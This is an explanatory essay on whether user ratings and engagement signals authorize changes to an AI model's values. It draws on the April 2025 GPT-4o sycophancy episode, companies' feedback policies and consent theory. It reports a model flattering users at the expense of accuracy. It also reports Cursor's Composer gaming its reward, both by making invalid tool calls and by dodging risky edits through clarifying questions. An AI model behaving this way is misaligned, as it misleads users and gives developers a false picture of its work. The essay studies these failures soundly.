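# Whether aggregate user feedback authorizes changes to an AI model's values

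## How user ratings change a model, and what happened to GPT-4o

Companies that run AI chatbots collect two kinds of user feedback. Explicit ratings are deliberate reactions to a reply, such as clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button that most chat windows show beneath it. Engagement signals are logged behaviour that a company reads as a sign of satisfaction, such as continuing a chat or returning the next day. User feedback does not include the judgements of annotators whom developers pay to grade replies. Developers use user feedback to see how a product is doing, and some also train new versions of their models on it.

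Training on user ratings can change how a model behaves in conversations very unlike those users rated. If users tend to reward reassurance, the model may reassure them when it should correct them, whatever the topic. A value change is a lasting shift of this kind, caused by training, in what a model tends to favour or promote across many conversations. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that a model holds values as a person does.

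The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had made the change partly using signals from users, which raises the question of whether those users authorized it. Authorization is an act or procedure that gives someone the standing to make a change they would otherwise have no right to make. Deciding whether user feedback qualifies requires some knowledge of how ratings affect a model.

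### From a thumbs-up to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a technical account of the GPT-4o episode, describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They first fine-tune it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and each response receives one or more scores, called reward signals. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

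Users can rate only the replies they see, but during reinforcement learning the model writes large numbers of new replies that no user will ever see. Developers usually score these with a reward model, a second model trained to predict a score. They often train it on comparisons, in which a person picks one of two answers to the same question and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the standard formula puts the probability that a person picks A at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Thumbs ratings allow a simpler method, because the reward model can estimate the probability that a reply will get a thumbs-up and use that as the score. Meta has run an experiment like this with heart reactions. OpenAI has not said exactly how it turned ChatGPT's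 thumbs ratings into a score.

The prediction is rough even under good conditions. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* gives figures from InstructGPT, the 2022 study in which OpenAI applied the method to its language models. Two hired raters judging the same pair of answers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicted people's picks correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Those raters compared two answers, while a ChatGPT user who taps thumbs up or down usually sees one and has no instructions about what the rating should measure. The reward model generalizes from these ratings to replies for other people on other subjects.

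Ratings are also only one input. OpenAI wants its reward signals to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. OpenAI does not publish its weights or its formula, but the simplest version, a weighted sum, is enough to show why the weights matter.

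Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on accuracy and has a predicted thumbs-up rate of 0.4. A flattering reply scores 0.5 on accuracy and has a predicted thumbs-up rate of 0.9. If training gives accuracy a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up rate a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.68. If both weights are 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the thumbs-up weight is above 0.6. The same user ratings can therefore push the model toward candor or toward flattery, depending on that weight.

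### Selection by A/B test

User behaviour can also influence which model people get without any training on ratings. Before a release, developers commonly run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a different version and compares the results. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind once a candidate model has passed its other checks, and looks at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The test affects which candidate is released but leaves every candidate's parameters unchanged.

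One such choice has only a weak influence on the model. Picking one candidate out of eight supplies at most three bits of information, whereas a reward model can draw on millions of ratings. But the choices accumulate, because engineers build the next round of candidates on the version that won. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. A developer could therefore promise never to train on thumbs-up ratings and still end up, after enough releases, with a model selected according to its users' habits.

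What the company measures determines which habits count. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces how usage figures gained importance at OpenAI. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that colleagues had found this controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by how impressive its results were. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. A company spokesperson defended the practice, saying that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may often be true, but people also return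 for other reasons, and the return rate alone does not distinguish between them.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into an update. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

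Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought the new signal had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

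OpenAI's account is tentative. The company called it an early assessment, did not disclose what the primary signal measured, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct way to isolate its effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is also uncertain how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described training on these ratings as part of the company's ordinary method, while in its later account the company said the April update added a further reward signal based on them. On either reading, the fault lay in the balance between signals, which OpenAI's engineers had set.

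The candidate then went through the usual checks and generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model against fixed sets of questions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had produced many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

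One check did raise concerns. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a vibe check, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the difference bears on how much the company knew when it gave the user numbers more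 weight.

OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the unease of some testers. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it has since called wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had improved both intelligence and personality. The company did little else to publicize the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. It later admitted that its release notes had told users too little. Users complained at once and posted examples of unearned praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI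 monitored early use, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

So two groups of users reached opposite verdicts on the same model within a short time. The people in the A/B test liked it, as far as the metrics could show, but the people who spoke up after the launch, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, hated it. Neither group was a fair sample of opinion about the change. The testers reacted to replies one at a time, without being told that the model had become more flattering, and the few who complain in public are self-selected. OpenAI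 acted on the first group's reactions when it launched the model and on the second's when it withdrew it, and both times it had to decide for itself how much the reactions meant.

The withdrawal did not fully undo the shift. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included GG. The company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A user who returns for better code also gets the flattery, and the daily return rate rises whether the code or the flattery brought the user back.

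In the first of its two posts, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It added that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the model's default behaviour. In the second post, it promised to treat problems of personality and deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. Long-term satisfaction is still a user signal, though, and somebody has to decide how to measure it and how much it should count.

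OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to increase usage. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", warning staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and the reporters place many of them in the spring and summer, after the rollback. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects (Tech Times,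 *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026).

### Who trains on user feedback in late 2026

The large chatbot companies disclose how they use ratings mostly in privacy policies, which describe what a company may do with a rating but seldom what it has done. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs button, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

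Anthropic's rules for its chatbot Claude are structured similarly. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways the company may use consumers' chats to improve its models, one of which is through the thumbs buttons. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but these customers can also open a chat to training by rating a reply.

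Google collects chats from further back. In its Gemini chatbot, the Keep Activity setting controls whether the company may use future chats to improve its AI. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying help pages make an exception for feedback. If someone with the setting off submits a rating or comment, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context, has trained staff review the material, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. On AI Studio, Google's site for software developers, users also sometimes see two responses side by side and vote for one. Google's *Feedback* policy covers these votes as well as thumbs ratings.

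Other companies have disclosed less. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the privacy policy Facebook published in December 2025 covers the feedback people give to Meta's AI, which shows that Meta collects it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, also from December 2025, found no disclosure of how Elon Musk's company xAI acquires its training data.

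Permission to train on a rated conversation does not establish that a developer uses the rating as a reward signal. The developer could instead use the conversation as an example to imitate, a test case or a bug report. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update remains unusual in confirming that user ratings became a reward signal for a named release of a mass-market chatbot. People other than the user may also judge a chat. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes Project Lily, in which paid contractors review real users' ChatGPT conversations.

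The most explicit account of training a model on its users' responses is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. It describes how the company Cursor updates Composer, the model behind its code editor. Cursor deploys a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (short chunks of text) from people's interactions with it. The company turns their responses into reward signals, which it uses to adjust the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious loss of quality. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

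Most of the feedback Cursor reports is user behaviour. Its engineers track whether the code Composer wrote stays in the user's project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, retention of its code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. A programmer who deletes a suggestion and types an irritated correction may therefore help train the next version without rating anything.

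Cursor also found that training could raise the score without improving the work. The engineers had at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer therefore received no penalty for a broken call on a difficult task, and training made such calls more common where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, the reward depended partly on Composer's edits, so the model was not penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward function.

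Jackson and colleagues find cases like these somewhat reassuring. They argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for code, which either runs or fails. It is less plausible for GPT-4o, because the test users had liked the behaviour that caused the trouble.

Composer's schedule is still unusual. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems which receive a reward signal in use should never stop learning, but they acknowledge that most deployed systems learn first and then stay fixed until their performance degrades. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the caution largely to trust, since a team needs good answers on issues such as data quality, deliberate data poisoning and how to reverse a bad update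 before it lets a live model change routinely. Frequent updates may become more common. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. Joint training does not by itself mean that Grok learns from its users every few hours, but the company now owns a working system for doing so.

### The argument that users have authorized the change

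Companies seldom claim outright that users have approved a change in a model's values, but the points that could be used to make that claim are common: users choose whether to press the feedback button, very many of them press it, feedback is promised to be democratic, and a launch went ahead because users liked the product. These points can be reconstructed as an argument with five premises, though no one cited here defends all of it.

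1. Giving a rating is an act of consent.
2. Many ratings add up to a collective decision.
3. Ratings show what users want.
4. Ratings are independent of the model that they approve.
5. The developer only carries out what the ratings call for.

Therefore, users have authorized the change.

The companies' policies partly support the first premise. Google tells people that giving feedback is always voluntary, and the companies publish what they may do with it. On this view, someone who presses the feedback button under those terms agrees to the consequences. The premise must be broader to cover how GPT-4o changed, because HH won its A/B test partly on users' daily returns, and people can return to a website without pressing a feedback button. For engagement signals, the argument needs tacit consent, which is consent given by conduct or silence.

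Even if every rating were an act of consent, each would bind only the person who gave it. But ChatGPT's default model is the same for everyone, including people who never rate anything and people who disliked the change. The second premise is meant to cover them by treating the ratings as collective authorization, in which a group authorizes something through a procedure that can bind members who disagree. Elections work this way, and the comparison gains force from ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a number few electorates approach. That figure doesn't show how many of them rate replies, though.

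If users have validly decided to change a model's values, they must have decided on a particular change, and the third premise is that their ratings show which one. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it yields a better model by definition. The difficulty is showing that the reward does capture what users want. A rating also concerns a single reply, whereas a value change affects how the model will behave in millions of later conversations. A defender therefore has to show that liking a reply is good evidence of wanting the value change.

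The fourth premise is meant to prevent circularity. Approval usually counts for less when the party seeking it has shaped it, which is why a seller's influence over a buyer's judgement can invalidate a sale. In Cursor's cycle, users react to the same version of the model that the next round of training will modify. This helps technically, because training works better on data from the current model, but it also means that the model's own conduct can affect users' verdicts on it.

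The fifth premise is meant to keep the developer out of the decision. If OpenAI chose the result and users only supplied some of the evidence, the authority for the change would have to come from OpenAI. The premise is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement that user feedback is critical but "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That statement is not decisive, because an election official also interprets doubtful ballots without choosing the winner, and a defender can say that weighting the signals is similarly clerical.

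The premises depend on one another, and losing any one weakens the argument more than it might seem. Without the first two, the argument can still show that a change pleased or benefited people. That is a reason to make the change, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to make it, just as a surgeon still needs a patient's consent for an operation the patient needs. Without the third, users may have agreed to something, but nobody can tell what they agreed to.

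GPT-4o is a difficult case for the argument. If the favourable test results authorized the launch, the complaints of that weekend appear to have revoked that authority two days later, with no vote and no rule for deciding which reactions counted. A defender could reply that consent people can withdraw is better than consent they cannot, and that a company that reverses itself within days of an outcry looks responsive to its users. This reply works best for faults that users can see. Users noticed the flattery because the April update overdid it. Milder flattery, such as what remained in GG, would have drawn fewer complaints and might have kept its good ratings.

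## Whether giving a rating is an act of consent

The first premise is that giving a rating is an act of consent. In the sense the argument needs, consent changes what another person may do, but people also use the word for mere approval. A. John Simmons distinguishes these senses in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), because approving of something does not by itself create rights or obligations. If a woman hopes her neighbour will prune the tree in her garden, he still may not touch it until she agrees. Her agreement counts even if she gives it grudgingly.

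On its face, a thumbs-up expresses approval of a reply. For the premise to hold, it must also give the developer permission to make a lasting change to the model.

### The conditions for consent

Stephen Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019) lists three conditions for consent on which consent theorists generally agree. The act must be voluntary. The person must know that the act counts as consent and know, at least in general terms, what it permits. The person must also intend to consent, or to communicate consent. Simmons's *Consent* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds two more. The person must be competent, which can rule out children and people who are drunk or severely disturbed, and the content must be acceptable, so nobody can consent to become a slave. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), children may use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission.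 Some adults have also kept using it through a mental-health crisis. Competence therefore has some bearing on ratings, because a simple count of thumbs-ups includes those from both groups.

People can consent by staying silent. In Simmons's example, the chairman of a company board proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons holds that this tacit consent binds people as fully as a spoken yes, but he sets five conditions for it. First, people must know what is happening and see clearly that the situation calls for their consent. Second, they must have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do so. Third, they must know when that period ends. Fourth, objecting must be reasonably easy. Fifth, objecting must not bring them serious harm, since silence would mean little if the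 chairman had objectors dismissed and jailed.

The conditions about awareness, time and a clear deadline rule out silence that comes from misunderstanding. The conditions about the ease and consequences of objecting rule out silence from people who could not object or were afraid to.

### Consent by living in a country

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people consent to a government by living under it. Ratings raise a similar question, because in both cases very few people have expressly agreed to anything, but many have acted in ways that someone might read as agreement. John Locke held in the late seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether by owning land there or just by travelling on a highway. Frank observes in *Against Normative Consent* that because so few people had consented, most traditional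 theories weakened the conditions for consent to fit what most citizens already did. A developer with hundreds of millions of users and no signed approvals may be tempted to weaken the conditions in the same way, by counting ratings as consent.

David Hume objected that staying in a country is often not a free choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts his comparison of a citizen to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. Staying aboard hardly shows that the man accepts the captain's authority, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

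Simmons objects mainly to Locke's neglect of intention. He thinks consent is an attractive basis for government because it protects people from becoming bound unknowingly or against their will, and that protection disappears if they can consent without meaning to. In his view, Locke confused signs of consent, which express an intention to consent, with acts that only "imply consent". An act can imply consent by showing that a person would have agreed if asked, by making it foolish for them to refuse, or by placing them under the same obligation as if they had agreed. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having consented to them. The obligation comes from something else, such as fairness to the people whose cooperation benefits the player.

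Simmons also considers whether a state could turn residence into real consent by offering a formal choice. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any man who reaches adulthood may take his property and leave, and that by staying he agrees to obey. Simmons accepts that such a procedure could give people a clear question and a deadline. He doubts that it could make the burden of refusing small enough, because emigrants cannot take their home, family and friends with them.

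Puryear defends Locke's side of the dispute, starting by dropping the intention condition. On a visit to Barbados, he entered a port terminal with a sign that read "ENTERING THIS FACILITY IS DEEMED VALID CONSENT TO SCREENING OR INSPECTION." He understood the sign, but he only wanted to reach Bridgetown and did not intend to be searched or to tell the officials that they could search him. Yet if they had tried, he could hardly have objected that he never intended to consent. Puryear thinks it is enough that he knew what entering meant and entered freely. Without the sign, or some other way of knowing, he would have had a valid complaint.

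Puryear extends the point to inaction with an example. The host of a party announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to let him charge their credit card for cleaning. A guest hears this, becomes absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host is allowed to charge the card, although the guest never decided to stay.

He also weakens the knowledge condition. A person need not know that an act counts as consent, so long as others could reasonably expect them to know. Simmons conceded in later work that a man who orders a meal without realizing that restaurants charge for food still owes the money if his ignorance is inexcusable. Puryear argues that educated adults understand that they submit to another country's laws by entering it, so they should see that they submit to their own country's laws by staying. Terence Rajivan Edward, in *Unintentional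 Consent*, reaches a similar view by changing Simmons's boardroom example so that one member daydreams through the chairman's question and says nothing. Edward thinks the others could fairly hold him to the new date, because he was responsible for not paying attention.

Puryear answers Hume's objection with Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear believes most residents of liberal democracies are in the same position, and guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would rather live elsewhere. He makes an exception for people who want to stay only because of brainwashing or similar manipulation.

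Puryear's examples make a good case against a strict intention condition, which would let people escape their agreements by pointing to what they had privately meant. But if consent doesn't depend on what a person intended, it depends much more on what they had been told. In his examples, the terminal had a sign and the host made an announcement. Residence has neither, so Puryear has to rely on an inference that he thinks people ought to draw.

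### One thumbs-up with three kinds of notice

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks a chatbot whether he was right. It says he was, and he taps thumbs-up. He acts voluntarily, at least if the chatbot has not manipulated him into liking the answer. Nobody made him rate the answer, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that users have no obligation to give feedback. Whether he has consented to a change in the model depends on the other two conditions.

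A user who gives a good rating without having seen any notice about ratings means only that he liked the answer, so on Simmons's account he has not consented to anything else. On Puryear's account, the question is whether he should have known that his rating could be taken as consent to something more. People often rate taxi rides and hotel rooms, and they can reasonably be expected to know that a company learns from the scores. But they have no reason to think that a good score for one driver permits the taxi firm to change how all its drivers treat passengers.

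Someone who thinks a rating is consent might compare it to a vote. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that many people vote with little awareness of what they are doing and without intending to consent to anything. Someone who no longer thinks consent requires intention may find that reply too strict, since voters do know that elections put people in office. But the man who presses the thumbs-up button doesn't know that anything is being decided.

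Now suppose a notice beside the button tells him that the company trains its models on ratings. He then knows that his tap may affect the model. The defender can point out that Puryear requires knowledge only "at some level of generality". Residents do not know every law of their country either. Perhaps the man has consented to whatever changes his rating helps cause.

But unlike a resident, who can look up a law, the man cannot look up the change. He may think he is teaching the model to be kinder or briefer, but the effect depends on how a reward model generalizes from his rating and on weights he cannot see. Even OpenAI misjudged the April 2025 update after testing it. Puryear's weaker condition covers what people could reasonably be expected to know, and users could not be expected to foresee a result that surprised the company.

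People can consent to uncertain results, as volunteers in a drug trial do. But in a properly run trial, the researchers first explain the risks they know about. OpenAI's staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk. If the notice had warned that training on ratings could make the model flatter people, there would be a much stronger case that users who still tapped the button had accepted that risk.

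In the third case, the man reads a specific notice that every thumbs-up this week will count as support for a version that agrees with users more often, so he now knows what he is permitting. On Puryear's account, he consents by tapping even if he only wanted to praise the reply, just as Puryear consented to a search when he only wanted to reach Bridgetown. Simmons would still ask whether the man meant to give permission.

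The specific notice also gives the button two meanings that may conflict. A user who likes a recipe cannot praise it without also supporting a more agreeable model, which she may not want. The developer could solve this by adding a separate question about the update, but it would then be asking for consent directly and would no longer need the rating for that purpose. She would also be consenting only for herself, unless some further procedure gave her answer force over other users.

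### Permission to use data and permission to change a model

The notices that companies give users concern data. Under the terms that have applied since January 2026, users agree that OpenAI may use their feedback "without restriction or compensation". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* limit that use to providing, maintaining, developing and improving its services. ChatGPT's feedback form includes a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models, so some users know that giving a rating can contribute to training.

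Anthropic counts a thumbs rating as feedback and reserves the right to use it however it chooses. In its help pages, Anthropic lists training, research and the study of user behaviour among the possible uses. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives making Gemini safer as one example of how the company uses ratings and the accompanying chats. Meta trains its AI partly on people's interactions with its AI features, and says the labels on its training data may include human ratings. In a notice about business chats, Meta tells people it may use their feedback and messages to improve its AI.

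Someone who rates a reply after seeing such a notice has plausibly permitted the company to use the conversation. Puryear's weaker condition might extend this to people who never read the terms, if others could reasonably expect them to, though that is debatable for long documents that companies revise often. But even if people are bound by terms they have not read, they are bound only to what those terms cover. None of these clauses states that a rating counts as approval of a change in how the model behaves. OpenAI's "without restriction" comes closest, but permission to use a rating for any purpose does not change what the person meant by it.

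Permission to train on a user's conversations is separate from consent to the resulting changes in the model, and the training setting controls only the first. Someone who opts out keeps their new, unrated conversations out of the training data but still gets the same updated model as everyone else. Someone who gladly shared every conversation may dislike the resulting model.

Edward quotes Simmons's earlier definition of consent as giving another person a special right to act in an area where the consenter is normally free to act. A user's conversations plausibly belong to that area, but the model does not, and Anthropic specifies that users gain no right or interest in its services beyond access and use. A company may therefore reply that it needs nobody's permission to alter its own product. That reply is reasonable for a change in tone, but weaker for a change that leads the model to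 mislead people for their own comfort, because people have a claim against being misled this way whoever owns the software. A user might waive that claim for themselves, but only if they knew the change would affect it.

Under EU and UK data-protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. According to its European notice, Google uses Gemini chats and feedback to improve its models on the basis of the "legitimate interests" of the company and its users. It relies on consent for certain features, such as Voice Match and Memory, and when people allow it to use their audio recordings to improve its services. The legal standard for consent is demanding, so users may still have consented in the moral sense. But if Google does not treat an ordinary thumbs-up as legal consent to the use of data, it would be strange to treat the same click as consent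 to something larger, such as a change to the model's values. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes in-app and email notices to people in the EU, with a link to a form for objecting to the use of their data. The form has no question about how the AI should behave.

Anthropic has come closer to offering the kind of choice that Simmons describes. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), people with consumer accounts had until 28 September 2025 to choose whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats. The question was clear, and users could easily refuse by switching off a setting and keep using Claude. Anthropic asked only about data, which it said it would use to make its models more capable and strengthen safeguards against misuse. Still, the episode shows that a company can ask all its consumer users a direct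 question and wait for their answers.

Permission to change the models appears elsewhere in the terms. OpenAI reserves the right to update its services in the usual course of development, and tells users who disagree to stop using the services. It promises 30 days' notice only for changes to the terms themselves that would materially harm users. Anthropic may modify its services at any time without notice. These clauses give the companies a much more direct legal basis for changing a model than aggregate ratings do.

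Frank argues that asking for a person's consent again is superfluous when an earlier agreement already settles what they must do, but that anything the agreement leaves open calls for a new choice. If the terms of service already permit a change in a model's values, a rating adds no permission. If the terms are too vague to permit the change, users need a new choice about it, and rating a single reply does not give them one.

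A developer could write into its terms that every thumbs-up counts as consent to the changes it helps to produce. Edward points out that, similarly, a person who knowingly joins a board whose rules treat silence as agreement may then consent to later proposals without intending to. But the board's chairman has to state each proposal clearly before anyone's silence counts, and a user bound by the developer's terms would still have no proposal to consider.

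### Coming back the next day

A thumbs-up is at least a deliberate message to the company. Engagement signals come from things people do for other reasons, often without knowing that anyone is keeping a record. Someone who reads the privacy notice for Gemini can learn that Google collects logs of their interactions, keeps information about how often they use the service until they delete their account, and uses such data to measure performance and improve its services, but not that coming back counts as approval of anything. People in an A/B test know even less if nobody has told them that they are using a different version. They are like visitors to the port terminal with the sign taken down, and Puryear accepts that those visitors would not have consented.

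However, the defender has a stronger case on voluntariness than Locke did. A chatbot user who dislikes an update can switch to a rival in minutes, which is far easier than leaving one's country or jumping off Hume's ship. For most people, leaving is easy enough to meet Simmons's condition about the consequences of objecting. It is harder for those with years of work stored in one service, or for the users who felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. The people most attached to a chatbot also tend to return most often, so many of the daily returns counted may come from those who would find it hardest to leave.

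Simmons's other conditions are much harder to meet. OpenAI barely announced the April 2025 update and set no period for objections or date after which silence would count as agreement. The return rate is also a poor measure of dissent, because someone who comes back to complain about the flattery, or to tell the chatbot to stop, still adds to it.

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, proposes a more permissive definition of tacit consent, as the absence of active dissent, instead of tying it to residence. Applied to chatbots, this definition would suit developers, because most users never complain. The April update would still not meet it, since people protested at once. The milder flattery that survived the rollback might, but people cannot decide to leave a change unopposed if they have not noticed it.

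The defender could claim instead that return visits merely imply consent, because they show that users would have agreed if OpenAI had asked. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons accepts a limited version of this argument, which appeals to what people would have consented to if they had been able, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. But ChatGPT's users are conscious and already using OpenAI's product, so the company can ask them whether they agree.

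### Approval after the fact

A developer might concede that users gave no permission beforehand but argue that they approved the change later by continuing to use the model. In the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), later approval is called ratification. Suppose a dealer buys a painting in a collector's name for more than she had allowed him to spend. She doesn't have to pay. But if she learns all the relevant facts and decides to keep the painting, she has ratified the purchase, and it binds her as if she had authorized it from the start.

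Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States agency law, a person can ratify an act through conduct as well as words. The conduct must justify a reasonable belief that the person consents, and keeping the benefits of a deal can be enough. A user who keeps using an updated chatbot therefore seems somewhat like the collector who keeps the painting.

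Under the Restatement, however, a ratification does not bind someone who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware of lacking it. If the dealer concealed that the painting was a copy, the collector is not bound by hanging it on her wall. For a change in a model's values, the material facts would include that the model had changed, in what direction and by how much. Most ChatGPT users had little of this information on the weekend after the April update. They could see odd replies but had no account of what OpenAI had altered, and the company itself was still working out what had gone wrong.

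Users who later read OpenAI's two posts were better informed. Some of them also knew from Altman's remark that the restored version was too sycophantic as well, and kept using it. They come closest to having ratified a change. Under agency law, they could not ratify the better coding and reject the flattery, because a principal must ratify all of a transaction or none of it. But keeping a benefit generally does not ratify anything if the person was entitled to it anyway. A subscriber who had paid for the month was entitled to use ChatGPT whether or not they approved of how it behaved.

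A defender could reply that the knowledge rule protects only people who do not realize that they are missing something. Someone who knows that they lack the facts and goes ahead anyway takes the risk, and everyone who uses a chatbot knows that companies update their models and do not explain everything. But this is only general awareness. The collector also knows that dealers sometimes overpay, and that does not mean she accepts every purchase her dealer might make. She takes a risk on a particular purchase when she knows about it and chooses not to ask more. Likewise, users can take a risk on an update only if they know that there has been one that might matter to them.

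The doctrine also applies only when the person who acted did so, or claimed to do so, on the principal's behalf. If the dealer had bought the painting for himself, he could not make the collector pay by showing that she admired it. OpenAI changes its own product on its own behalf, so ratification is only an analogy here. A developer that relied on the analogy would also have to accept an agent's duties, including acting loyally for the principal and passing on information that the principal would want. Those duties are hard to reconcile with a right to modify the service without notice.

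Continued use could still come close to ratification, but the developer would have to announce the change plainly, publish examples of how the replies differ, and keep the earlier version available long enough for people to compare the two and go back. Anyone who then chose the new version would have approved it knowingly, at least for their own use. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates is a step in this direction, but if the earlier version is unavailable, people must still accept the change or leave. This approach would not work on Cursor's schedule, because programmers would barely have time to learn what had changed in one version of Composer before another replaced it.

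## Whether many ratings add up to a collective decision

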